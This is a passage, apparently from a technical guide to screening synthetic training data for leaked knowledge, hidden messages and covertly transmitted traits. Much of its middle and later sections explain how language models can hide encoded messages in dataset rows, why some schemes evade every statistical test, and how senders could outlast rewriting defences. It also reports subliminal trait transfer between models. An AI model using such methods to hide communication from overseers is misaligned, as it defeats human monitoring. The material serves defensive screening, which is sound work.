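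Which rows to remove therefore depends on what the developer wants to claim. To claim that the student can solve problems it has not seen, the developer has to remove restatements, translations, and rows that differ from a test item only in names and numbers. Removing rows that merely share a method with a test item makes sense when the benchmark is supposed to test whether the student can find the method by itself, as in competitive programming. It makes little sense for a benchmark of routine exercises, where a newly written test would support the claim better than a stricter filter.

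The judge's prompt has to state where the developer draws the line, because the prompt determines the count. Spiesberger and colleagues used different prompts for their two benchmarks. For MBPP, the judge had to decide whether two texts described the same programming task, and for CodeForces, whether seeing one problem could help to solve the other. Their figures of 100 and 76 percent therefore do not measure quite the same thing. Without the judge's instructions, a contamination rate is about as hard to interpret as an n-gram result without the value of n.

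## Finding facts that the text should not be able to know

A screener can compare a reworded test question with the original, but some leaks have no original. The only sign of them is a claim that doesn't fit the row's supposed source. The claim may be too recent, like a mention of penicillin in a diary from 1925. It may be too exact, like a January 2016 forecast that got the Brexit vote right to a tenth of a percent. Or it may focus too accurately on what later mattered, as when a survey of small computer companies, supposedly written in 1976, praises only the few that later became giants.

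In forecasting, a model can seem to predict an event that its training data already described. Economists call this look-ahead bias. A developer who has a current model write forecasts "from 2016" as training data risks this bias in every row, because the current model was trained on text that describes how 2016 turned out.

### Models with a historical cutoff

Some developers train models only on text from before a chosen date. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans called these models "vintage" and suggested uses for them in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2019 could make genuine forecasts about the pandemic. Such models are a hard test for a filter because the protected content is everything people learned after the cutoff, and nobody can list all of that.

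*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Later text can get into such a corpus through a wrong catalogue date, or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. The team therefore built a document-level n-gram classifier and used it to filter out anachronistic documents.

Some later knowledge still got in. Asked about the US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. (The announcement attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in a caption but to an earlier, smaller version in the main text.) The final model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An n-gram classifier can easily miss a document about Roosevelt's presidency, because his name and the word "president"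 were both common in 1930, when he was governor of New York.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes in detail the use of a word list on 298,102 files of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. Many words that looked modern turned out to be old. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were in use by 1918. Dates after 1918 were also unreliable signs of modern text. A loan from 1908 ran until 1968, a comic story from 1905 took place in 1953, and the software that converted the scans to text had misread 1289 as 1989. The final rule excluded any document containing a word like "gestapo", but counted weaker signs, such as late dates, only in combination with others, such as modern spelling.

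Filtering reduced the number of documents containing "hitler" from 331 to 0. This confirms that the filter ran, but it is little evidence of how much later text remains, because the word is on the filter's own list. Kocur acknowledges that later text without modern words or dates gets through. A check of library records found some later text that the catalogue dates had missed. After training, a closer reading of one library's records found another 90 documents that were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s.

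Catalogue dates also misled the team behind TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff trained on 54 billion tokens (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*). A journal's catalogue date may be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. The team traced two of the model's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes misdated in this way.

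### How post-training brings the present back

After training on old books, a model only continues text. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Then they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's replies to synthetic prompts, and trained talkie towards the replies that Sonnet judged better. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

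The last two steps created a second way for information to leak. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the researchers acknowledge that the judge's feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, the smaller version wrote in listicles. A judge can also pass on facts without writing any text, if information about what happened later leads it to prefer the correct one of two guesses about the future.

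Levine and colleagues found that vision-language models transcribe old scans more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts. A screener should therefore treat these models' transcriptions as model-generated data, even if the original book is from 1890.

Luo and colleagues tried to close the second route with a list of permitted words. They accepted a response only if every word came from its pre-1913 source passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", with some allowance for inflected forms and scanning errors. Numbers had to appear in the passage. Unlike a list of banned words, this list can be complete, so it keeps out "television" without anyone having to think of it. It can't keep out every later idea, since a passage that contains "second", "great" and "war" permits "the second great war". Modern models were also still involved, with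 Claude Opus writing the instructions for the first 1,000 examples and an LLM judge ranking the candidate responses.

To check their model and others for leaks, Luo and colleagues first measured how surprising each model found descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. The historical models' NLL rose around their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed nearly flat. Average NLL can hide a few leaked facts, so the team also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The table gives the share of these events that each model could describe correctly without just repeating the question. Answers with the wrong year could still count as correct.

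| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before post-training | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after post-training on about 1,000 examples | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, after post-training on 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 0.6% |

For talkie, the figures in the last column correspond to about three events before post-training and nine after it, out of 1,025. This doesn't show that the modern judge taught talkie six events. Talkie's recall of earlier events rose sixfold at the same time, so it may just have become better at answering. The low rates may also understate how many later events it learned. If talkie could recall leaked events as easily as earlier ones, nine correct answers would imply that it had learned roughly 17 of them. The true number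 may well be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents. But some of the nine answers may be good guesses from the wording of the question.

### COVID-19 in forecasts from 2019

Historical models try to exclude later knowledge from the start. Most teachers have it, and their developers can only tell them not to use it. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with 1,000 corporate earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the opening of each call and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020, considering only information available up to the call. (A later paper on economic recall by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), *Total Recall?*, attributes this result to GPT-4, but the original used Llama.)

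The string "COVID-19", which did not exist in 2019, appeared in 6.8 percent of the outputs. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2 percent, so the instruction removed less than half of the leaks. A keyword filter would catch all of them. The model also predicted that the video-call company Zoom would risk facing competition as "more companies shift to remote work", which a filter would have more trouble with. Someone could reasonably have written that in 2019, but remote work was also about to become far more important.

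Sarkar and Vafa looked for this less obvious kind of leak by comparing word frequencies with those in a control set. For the control set, the model predicted risks for 2019 from 1,000 calls held in 2018.

| The output contains | Risks for 2019 | Risks for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| "pandemic", "disease outbreak" or "supply chain" | 19.7% | 26.6% |

The leak is a change in how often "supply chain" appears. No single output containing it reveals anything, and banning the phrase wouldn't be sensible. Compared with the control rate, about a quarter of the 2020 outputs in the second row are surplus, but a screener can't tell which ones.

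The published totals also show that deleting every output containing "COVID-19" would have removed nearly all of the measured shift. Adding "pandemic" and "disease outbreak" to the search for "COVID-19" raises the share of matching outputs from 6.8 to 8.0 percent, so only 1.2 percent used the general terms without naming the disease, compared with 2.2 percent in the control set. The share that mentioned supply chains but neither of the other terms rose from 17.5 to 18.6 percent, well within sampling error. A screener should therefore run the keyword filter first and compare frequencies in the remaining outputs.

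The control set also has a weakness because business news differed between 2018 and 2019 for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. A better control gives the same prompts to a model without the later knowledge. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes this comparison using models with yearly data cutoffs. The models rated news headlines to predict stock returns. Simulated portfolios based on these ratings earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) using models with data only up to the previous year, and 33.0 using the latest model.

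Crane and colleagues point out that good forecasts alone are weak evidence of leakage, because language models may be good at forecasting. Sarkar and Vafa avoided this problem by choosing events that hardly anyone can forecast. In US House elections with margins of 0.5 to 2 percent, Llama 2 picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time from the candidates' biographies. To separate memory from skill, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to have been in the model's training data, and treats a positive correlation between that likelihood and accuracy as a sign of look-ahead bias.

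### Checking a claim

To judge a single row, a screener can have a model split it into separate claims and list every name, date and number. The screener then writes down what the supposed author could have known, including anything in the teacher's prompt. This takes care, because the unemployment rate for March, for instance, isn't public in March. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often recalled release dates roughly but missed some by a few days, so on a typical day it was likely to treat some unreleased figures as already published. It also mixed first estimates of economic growth with later revisions. A row that quotes the revised figure before the revision is a stronger sign of leakage than one that matches the first estimate.

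Then the screener compares each claim with sources from before and after the supposed date. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, automated this for facts about Wikipedia topics. An LLM judge looked for each claim in an archived version of the page from around that date and in the latest version, and counted it as leaked if it appeared only in the latest. This method also flags old facts that Wikipedia's editors added late. Wrong dates cause other false alarms. One of *ExAnte*'s example questions sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so a correct answer would not be a leak.

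The same benchmark shows why a developer should check the rows even after telling the teacher to respect the cutoff. With an explicit instruction, GPT-4o's leakage rate on stock prices fell from 86.6 to 7.2 percent, but on lists of research papers it rose from 82.0 to 86.1 percent. The average gap between GPT-4o's stock predictions and those of human analysts also grew from about 72 to 491 dollars, so a predicted price can be free of leakage and still be useless.

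For a number, the screener needs to know how likely an honest guess was to come so close. Suppose that a row predicts a company's revenue, and that a reasonable guess could fall anywhere between 100 million and 1 billion dollars. Suppose also that the guess is log-uniform, which means that equal ratios are equally likely: a guess between 100 and 200 million is as likely as one between 200 and 400 million. The chance of landing within 0.5 percent of the true value is then

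log₁₀(1.005 / 0.995) ≈ 0.0043, or about 0.43 percent.

Two independent hits have a chance of 0.0043², or about 0.002 percent, which is roughly 1 in 53,000.

In a dataset with 10,000 such guesses, about 43 will come this close by luck, so a single hit proves little. Stronger evidence would be a hit rate clearly higher than 0.43 percent, or higher than in a control set. The hits also have to be independent. A forecast of 51.9 percent for leaving the European Union and 48.1 percent for remaining counts as one hit, because the second number follows from the first.

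The range has to be realistic too. Liu and colleagues count a predicted stock price as leaked if it is within 3 percent of the real price a year later. The log-uniform assumption gives a guess a 2.6 percent chance of being that close, but nobody guesses a share price from a range that wide. A forecaster who repeats today's price will be within 3 percent whenever the price has barely moved. To reduce false alarms, Liu and colleagues first ask the model for the price without any cutoff, and leave out cases where it can't give it. A screener can run the same check on the teacher.

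### Exact but false

An exact, true claim that the author could not have known is a sign of leakage. If the claim is exact but false, the teacher more likely made it up. The screener may want to delete the row in either case, but only a leak calls for searching the teacher's prompt and source documents and checking other rows from the same prompt.

Some rows contain both leaked facts and errors. In talkie's answer about Roosevelt, the names of the laws are evidence of leakage, but the answer wrongly dates the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935. Congress passed both in 1933. A checker that looked only at the dates would conclude that the answer was invented. Models often remember later events imperfectly, so a nearly correct detail can also be a leak.

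Some invented numbers can be identified without any outside source. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised to check psychology papers, looks for impossible averages. Suppose a row reports an average of 3.47 from 20 people who each gave a whole-number score. The scores must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 20 is 69.4. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 scores can produce 3.47.

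With 20 scores, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test catches about 80 percent of averages that someone made up at random. With 100 scores or more, every ending is possible and the test catches nothing. The test also works only if the number of scores is right. If one of the 20 people didn't answer, an average of 3.47 is possible, because 66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47. It is also possible with all 20 people if each person's score is the average of five whole-number answers, because the 100 answers can total 347.

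GRIM finds errors and fabrications, not leaks. If a teacher correctly copies the average from a confidential study, the number passes.

### Facts spread over many rows

A claim-by-claim check assumes that some row contains the claim. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when no row does. They were concerned that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough hints for a model to work it out.

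In one experiment, researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on rows that stated its distance or direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, but three distances usually narrow it to a single point. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with 5,045 rows for each hidden city and some random error in the distances. They then asked the model which city each number stood for, with none of the rows in the prompt and no step-by-step reasoning. It named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country.

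Other tasks required the model to combine even weaker evidence. In one, each row contained a single toss of a biased coin, and the question was whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. A single toss is almost no evidence either way, and the researchers calculated that a confident answer needs at least 122 tosses. They could still identify which coin each trained model had seen from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

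These results don't quite show that a model can reconstruct a fact its developer has censored everywhere. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris and its location, and only had to connect the city with a new label. The researchers also built each dataset around the hidden facts, whereas hints in real data would be scattered among many irrelevant rows. They described the ability as unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to be able to use it for anything dangerous. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that they tried with both, and models have improved a great deal since.

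Later studies found that models can draw conclusions about behaviour as well as facts. Models that had learned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-takers, according to a summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it act as if it came from the 19th century in general. The hints may also be in different datasets. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is about models that use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later, so a dataset that looks harmless by itself may complete information the student has already partly learned.

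A judge that reads one row at a time can't find a leak that is spread across several rows. A screener can group the rows that mention the same person, place or code name and ask a strong model what they reveal together. GPT-3.5 failed to identify the cities when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 rows in its prompt, but they did not let it reason step by step. A current reasoning model would probably do much better. A more direct test is to train a student model on the dataset, ask it about the protected fact, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on unrelated rows.

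### Text without names

Removing names from a text doesn't always hide whom it is about, because the remaining details may fit only one person or company. Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from 100 earnings calls and asked GPT-4 to identify the company. It was right 70 percent of the time, and 61 percent when they removed product names too. In another test, they removed every year and month name from 1,000 calls held between 2003 and 2022 and asked GPT-4 to guess the year. The correlation between its guesses and the actual years was 0.79.

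These figures don't necessarily apply to private individuals. Much has been written about companies that hold earnings calls, and GPT-4's training data probably included some of it, perhaps even the calls themselves. Identifying a private person usually requires another source to match the details against, such as a staff list or a local newspaper.

Very few details may be enough to identify someone, though. Suppose a row gives no name but describes a 58-year-old woman who works as a vet in a town of 20,000 people. If 1 resident in 150 is a woman of that age, the town has about 133 of them. If 1 in 1,000 of these is a vet, we would expect 0.13 people to fit the description by chance, so the woman in the row is probably the only one, and a filter for names would not flag the row.

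A screener can measure the risk by asking a strong model to identify the subjects of a sample of rows where the answers are known. The sample should include whole rows and groups of rows about the same person, because Sarkar and Vafa found that GPT-4 identified more companies when it saw more of each call. Removing more details lowers the risk but makes the data less useful. For example, Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology company.

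### Where claim checking fails

Even experts often can't tell what an author could have known. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked three experts whether passages generated by language models were plausible for a writer in 1914. After a round of practice and discussion, the experts agreed on 79.4 percent of the passages, but they would have agreed on about 54 percent by chance. They found the task difficult and often had to look things up. Some of the hardest decisions were about attitudes, such as how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

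An automatic test of style can be worse. Underwood and colleagues trained a small model to estimate when a text was written, and ran it on passages by a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained on prose from 1905 to 1914. The estimated dates had almost the same distribution as those of real prose from the period. Human experts did better. Given one real passage and three by different models, they picked the real one 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, suggests that LLM judges can help. It found that reasoning models can usually recognise the weaknesses of their own answers about the past, although none of the models tested could represent the past fully convincingly.

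Some leaks contain no factual claim to check. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested how well six models estimate temperatures from historical texts. The models tended to overestimate the temperatures, even after the researchers removed dates and other signs of the period from the texts. If a teacher model with such a bias labels a dataset, each label may look reasonable, and the error will show only when someone compares many labels with measurements.

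Later knowledge can also affect which texts get into a dataset. Evans points out that a vintage model can never be completely free of leakage, because what people preserve from the past depends on what they later care about. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old financial news that covers only companies that still exist. Every article is authentic and correctly dated, but a model trained on the collection will overestimate how well small companies do, because the ones that failed are missing. Checking the articles' claims would not reveal this, so a screener has to find out how the articles were chosen.

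## Finding encoded messages, and the limit on finding them

Claim checking examines the claims in a row, but a row can also carry a message unrelated to those claims if a sender and a receiver have agreed on a code. This is a form of steganography, which hides the existence of a message. Encryption makes a message unreadable without the key, but anyone can still see that encrypted text is there. A sender who wants both kinds of protection encrypts the message first and then hides the result.

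*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic setting, in which two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write. For a training dataset, the warden is the screener, the sender is whoever controls the teacher or the software that runs it, and the receiver may be anyone who can download the dataset. Screeners need different tests for watermarks, which developers plant to trace text, and for statistical traits that nobody encoded on purpose.

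### How much a dataset can carry

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random. Often several continuations are equally acceptable. If four words fit equally well, whoever picks the word can send two bits, because the four options can stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. When the options are not equally likely, a sender who wants to keep each token as common as before can send at most the entropy of the choice, on average:

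H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. A choice among four equally likely words has 2 bits of entropy, while a choice between two words with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent has only 0.08 bits. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) notes that the output of large language models tends to have low entropy, which severely limits how much hidden information a text can carry.

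Even at one bit per row, a dataset of 10,000 rows can carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. That is enough for about 200 words of plain English or 78 encryption keys of 128 bits each.

The order of the rows can also carry a message. Because 10,000 different rows can be arranged in 10,000! ways, their order can encode up to log₂(10,000!) ≈ 118,458 bits, or nearly 15,000 bytes. Shuffling the rows with one's own random numbers erases such a message without reducing the data's quality. A message inside the rows survives shuffling if the receiver can restore their original order, for example by using the prompts.

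### Checks for crude encodings

Invisible characters are the easiest encoding to find because a program can search for them directly. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, used them to hide messages in 160 model-written answers. Their scanner flagged all 160 and none of the clean originals. Deleting invisible characters would also destroy the message, but the screener would not learn that it had been there, so it is better to count them first. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and emoji made of several symbols.

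Normalisation can also damage good rows. NFKC turns "x²" into "x2", which ruins a maths problem. Dimgba and Williams instead used NFC, which keeps the superscript but also leaves full-width letters unchanged. Their cleaning step had no effect on messages encoded in the choice of visible words. Yan and colleagues list other ways to hide messages that a search for invisible characters would miss, such as using ordinary spacing or choosing between British and American spellings.

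For common formats such as Base64 and hexadecimal, a screener can search for long runs of the format's characters, decode them, and look for readable text. This works better than adding encoded words to a keyword list, because Base64 converts three characters at a time, so a word's encoding depends on its position in the text. "Violin" in lower case becomes "dmlvbGlu", but "a violin" becomes "YSB2aW9saW4=", which does not contain the first string. If the sender encrypted the message first, decoding gives only noise, and the screener has to judge whether the row has a good reason to contain random-looking data. Rows of computer code often do, such as a commit hash or an embedded image.

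A compression program shortens text by using patterns in it, so the ratio of compressed to original size is a rough measure of randomness. Long passages of English usually shrink to less than half their original size. Random data in Base64 cannot shrink below about 75 percent of its original size, because each eight-bit character carries six random bits. The ratio is unreliable for short rows, and a short code in a long row hardly changes it.

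Character frequencies can also help reveal encoded text. The letter "e" makes up about 12 percent of the letters in English, whereas each of the 64 characters in random Base64 makes up about 1.6 percent. But writing a message backwards leaves its letter frequencies unchanged, and neither frequencies nor compression will reveal a message made of ordinary words.

Per-token NLL, which measures how improbable each token is under a model given its context, can catch more. Backwards text has a very high NLL, and slightly odd word choices raise it too. A screener should also look for text that is too predictable, because making message-bearing text more fluent can move its statistics further from those of normal text, as Yan and colleagues explain. Names, quotations and code raise NLL even when there is no hidden message, so it is best to compare rows with clean ones that the same teacher wrote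 for similar prompts.

Dimgba and Williams combined 17 measurements, most of them based on NLL, into a detector. They tested it on two ways of hiding a message in visible words. One restricted the choice of tokens throughout the answer and carried one bit per token. The other replaced a few words with synonyms and carried one to four bits per answer. They compared 104 clean answers with versions that carried each kind of message. At a threshold where the detector flagged only one clean answer, it caught 51 of the token-choice messages and one of the synonym messages.

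At that threshold, the detector was no more likely to flag an answer with a message hidden in its synonyms than a clean answer. About a third of the original 160 answers had no suitable words to replace, but hiding one to four bits in each of the others would still add up to 840 to 3,400 bytes over 10,000 rows. The researchers had trained the detector on the same hiding methods they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar code.

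The overall F1 score alone would have hidden this weakness. It was 0.893 across all three hiding methods, including invisible characters, but flagging every text would have scored 0.857 because three quarters of the texts carried messages.

### What current models can encode and read

Models can also hide messages when asked to. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports that in experiments from 2025, commercial models could hide messages of up to 24 bits with up to 65 percent accuracy. Open models trained for the task reached 60 percent with 4-bit messages.

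In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide short messages in answers to ordinary requests. They collected 7,200 answers under six encoding rules, then checked whether a program could reconstruct each message and, separately, whether a model that knew the rule could read it.

All three models read literal Base64 and hexadecimal almost every time, but they differed widely on less visible patterns. Gemini recovered 157 messages from 158 texts that all used one such pattern, while GPT recovered 19 and Claude one. An LLM judge's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score on a set of 72 texts from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30, but a screener usually can't give such instructions.

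A judge that reports a message may also be guessing. When the researchers changed one letter of the encoded message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message 44 times.

The program could find only the encodings its makers had thought of. Under one rule, Gemini recovered the message from 331 of its own 400 texts, although the program had at first found no literal encoding in any of them. The researchers then found patterns in the models' texts that the instructions had not specified, and added checks for them to the program. The new checks found messages in 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini, and matched none of the 1,500 texts that the researchers paired with unrelated messages. A screener who knows both the secret and the encoding can therefore search with few false alarms.

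These were small models, and larger ones may well be better at both hiding and reading messages.

### How small a difference a test can detect

A code usually makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. How easy this is to detect depends on the difference between two probability distributions, P_C for ordinary text and P_S for text that carries a message. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring this difference by KL divergence. In his definition, a system is ε-secure if

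D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln(P_C(x) / P_S(x)) ≤ ε

The sum covers every possible text x. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

This definition limits every test of the text, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A test reduces a dataset to one of two verdicts, and no processing of data can increase the KL divergence between its two possible sources. Let α be the chance of a false alarm on a clean dataset and β the chance of missing a message. For n independent rows with a divergence of at most ε each,

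α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ nε

With 5 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses, the left side is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. If ε is 0.001 nats, the test needs at least about 2,650 rows. Lowering both error rates to 1 percent raises that minimum to about 4,500. With a single row and 5 percent false alarms, no test can detect more than about 6 percent of the messages, while flagging rows at random would detect 5 percent.

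To see how small 0.001 nats is, suppose every row contains one choice between "big" and "large". Normally each word appears half the time, but the code makes "large" appear 52.2 percent of the time. This gives a divergence of about 0.001 nats per row.

If only a tenth of the rows carry the message and the screener doesn't know which, "large" appears 50.2 percent of the time overall. For small biases, the divergence grows with the square of the bias, so a tenth of the bias gives about a hundredth of the divergence. The test then needs at least 265,000 rows, about a hundred times as many as before.

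The bound shows when a test must fail, but having enough rows does not guarantee success. The screener has to estimate the ordinary distribution from clean rows and usually doesn't know the code, so a real test is likely to need more rows than the minimum.

However, crude codes can be much easier to detect than this example. At a more sensitive threshold, Dimgba and Williams's detector flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers and at least 72 of the 104 answers with synonym messages. The detector is too inaccurate at this threshold to judge single rows. But if every row in a dataset carried such a message, counting the flags in about two dozen rows would be enough to distinguish that dataset from a clean one, with error rates of roughly 5 percent.

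### Messages that leave no statistical trace

The divergence can also be exactly zero. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022) that an encoding method achieves this if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling combines two probability distributions into a joint one without changing either. Here, the two are the distribution of encrypted messages, which look like a series of fair coin tosses, and the distribution of the model's ordinary text.

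For example, suppose a model would write "big" 75 percent of the time and "large" 25 percent of the time, and the next encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table shows one possible coupling.

| | "big" | "large" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit is 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The bit is 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

The bottom row would be the same without a message, so counting words can't detect one. But a receiver who sees "large" knows that the bit is 1. If the receiver sees "big", 0 is twice as likely as 1, and further words can resolve the remaining uncertainty.

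Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a method based on this idea on GPT-2, an early language model, and on models of speech and images. The divergence they measured was no larger than the rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger on GPT-2's text.

The 2022 method made occasional errors and was slow with a large vocabulary, according to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026). That paper presents a faster method that also has zero divergence and uses around 100 percent of the available entropy.

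The guarantee holds only if the sender and receiver share a secret key and know the model's exact probabilities, the text arrives unchanged, and the sender controls how the software draws each token. A model that is only asked to hide a message normally lacks that control. This kind of steganography is therefore a smaller concern for a developer who runs the teacher on trusted software than for one who buys training data or downloads a public dataset.

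Exact probabilities are hard to reproduce. *STEALTH* (2026) describes how lower numerical precision and compressed model weights change a model's probabilities, which can break schemes that need those probabilities to match bit for bit. The receiver's software may also split the text into different tokens from those the sender drew. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports error rates of about 5 to 10 percent for 128-bit messages, depending on the model.

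These problems make a message harder for the receiver to decode, but they don't make it easier to detect, because the text still follows the model's ordinary distribution if the sender sampled correctly.

Yan and colleagues raise a different objection, that text matching a model's distribution may still seem unnatural to people. This is little help in screening synthetic data, because the rows are supposed to come from a model.

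No test on the text alone can succeed if the message leaves the teacher's distribution unchanged and the screener doesn't have the key. More rows won't help, because the divergence is zero for every row and therefore zero for the whole dataset. If the divergence is small but positive, no test can reach the desired error rates on a dataset with fewer rows than the bound requires.

Better evidence has to come from outside the text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) suggests that the usual text statistics may not be enough when someone has fine-tuned a model to hide content, and examines the model's internals instead.

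A developer can also try to reproduce each row from the teacher, the prompt and the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. Hardware differences can prevent an exact match even when nobody has interfered. The developer has to choose the seeds, because *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that a seed can carry a hidden message in standard software without changing the distribution of the output.

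### Destroying a message without finding it

Perfect security assumes a warden who reads the text and passes it on unchanged. A screener can break this assumption by having another model rewrite the rows. Dimgba and Williams used a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to reword answers without changing their meaning. For invisible characters, they used the cleaning step described above. The table shows how many of the 104 messages of each kind the receiver could no longer recover in full.

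| Answers the defence changed | Token-choice messages destroyed | Synonym messages destroyed | Invisible-character messages destroyed | Clean answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Those flagged at the sensitive threshold | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Those flagged at the strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

Rewriting was very effective, but a developer who rewrites only flagged rows leaves in place every message the detector misses. To guard against a code that no detector can find, the developer has to rewrite every row.

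A message may leak in part even if the receiver can't recover all of it. After the researchers rewrote all the answers, the decoder returned 946 bits for the token-choice messages, but only 469 were correct, about what guessing would produce.

Rewriting can still fail against a persistent sender. When Dimgba and Williams varied the rewriter's wording at random, synonym messages survived 10 of 312 rewrites. A sender who repeated a short message in thousands of rows might therefore get it through, especially with the error-correcting codes that Yan and colleagues describe. A sender could also encode the message in a row's content, such as which of two examples it uses, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve it.

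Dimgba and Williams also simulated a sender who switched between token choice and synonyms after each failure. The defence rewrote only flagged answers. By the last round, 12 of 48 messages got through, compared with 6 for a sender who never changed method. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main drawback of rewriting everything is damage to clean rows. Dimgba and Williams measured quality only with model-based scores, and they don't claim that people would find the rewritten answers equally useful. The damage depends on the type of row. Travel advice may be just as good when reworded, but changing a symbol can stop a program from running, and quotations have to stay word for word. If the rewriter is weaker than the teacher, it may also introduce errors and replace good explanations with worse ones. The student then learns partly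 from the rewriter, including any unwanted habits it has.

Regenerating the responses is more thorough. The developer keeps the prompts, discards the responses, and has a trusted model write new ones with fresh random numbers. No message in the old responses can survive, because the new ones don't depend on them. But the developer loses whatever made the original teacher worth using, and the prompts may carry a message of their own.

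Keeping only rows where the new answer agrees with the old one can limit the loss of quality, but it makes the selection depend on the old responses again. A sender who can predict the trusted model's answers could decide which rows survive by making the old answers right or wrong. A receiver with the full list of prompts could then read up to one bit per row from which ones are missing.

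## How a trait passes through rows that never mention it

A student model can acquire a teacher model's preference just by training on rows the teacher generated, even though the teacher encodes no message and the student knows no code. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect and named it. The full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

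### Owls in number sequences

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that applies to a whole conversation, saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter dropped every reply that broke the required format, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. These rows could contain only digits, whitespace and basic punctuation, 16 different characters in total.

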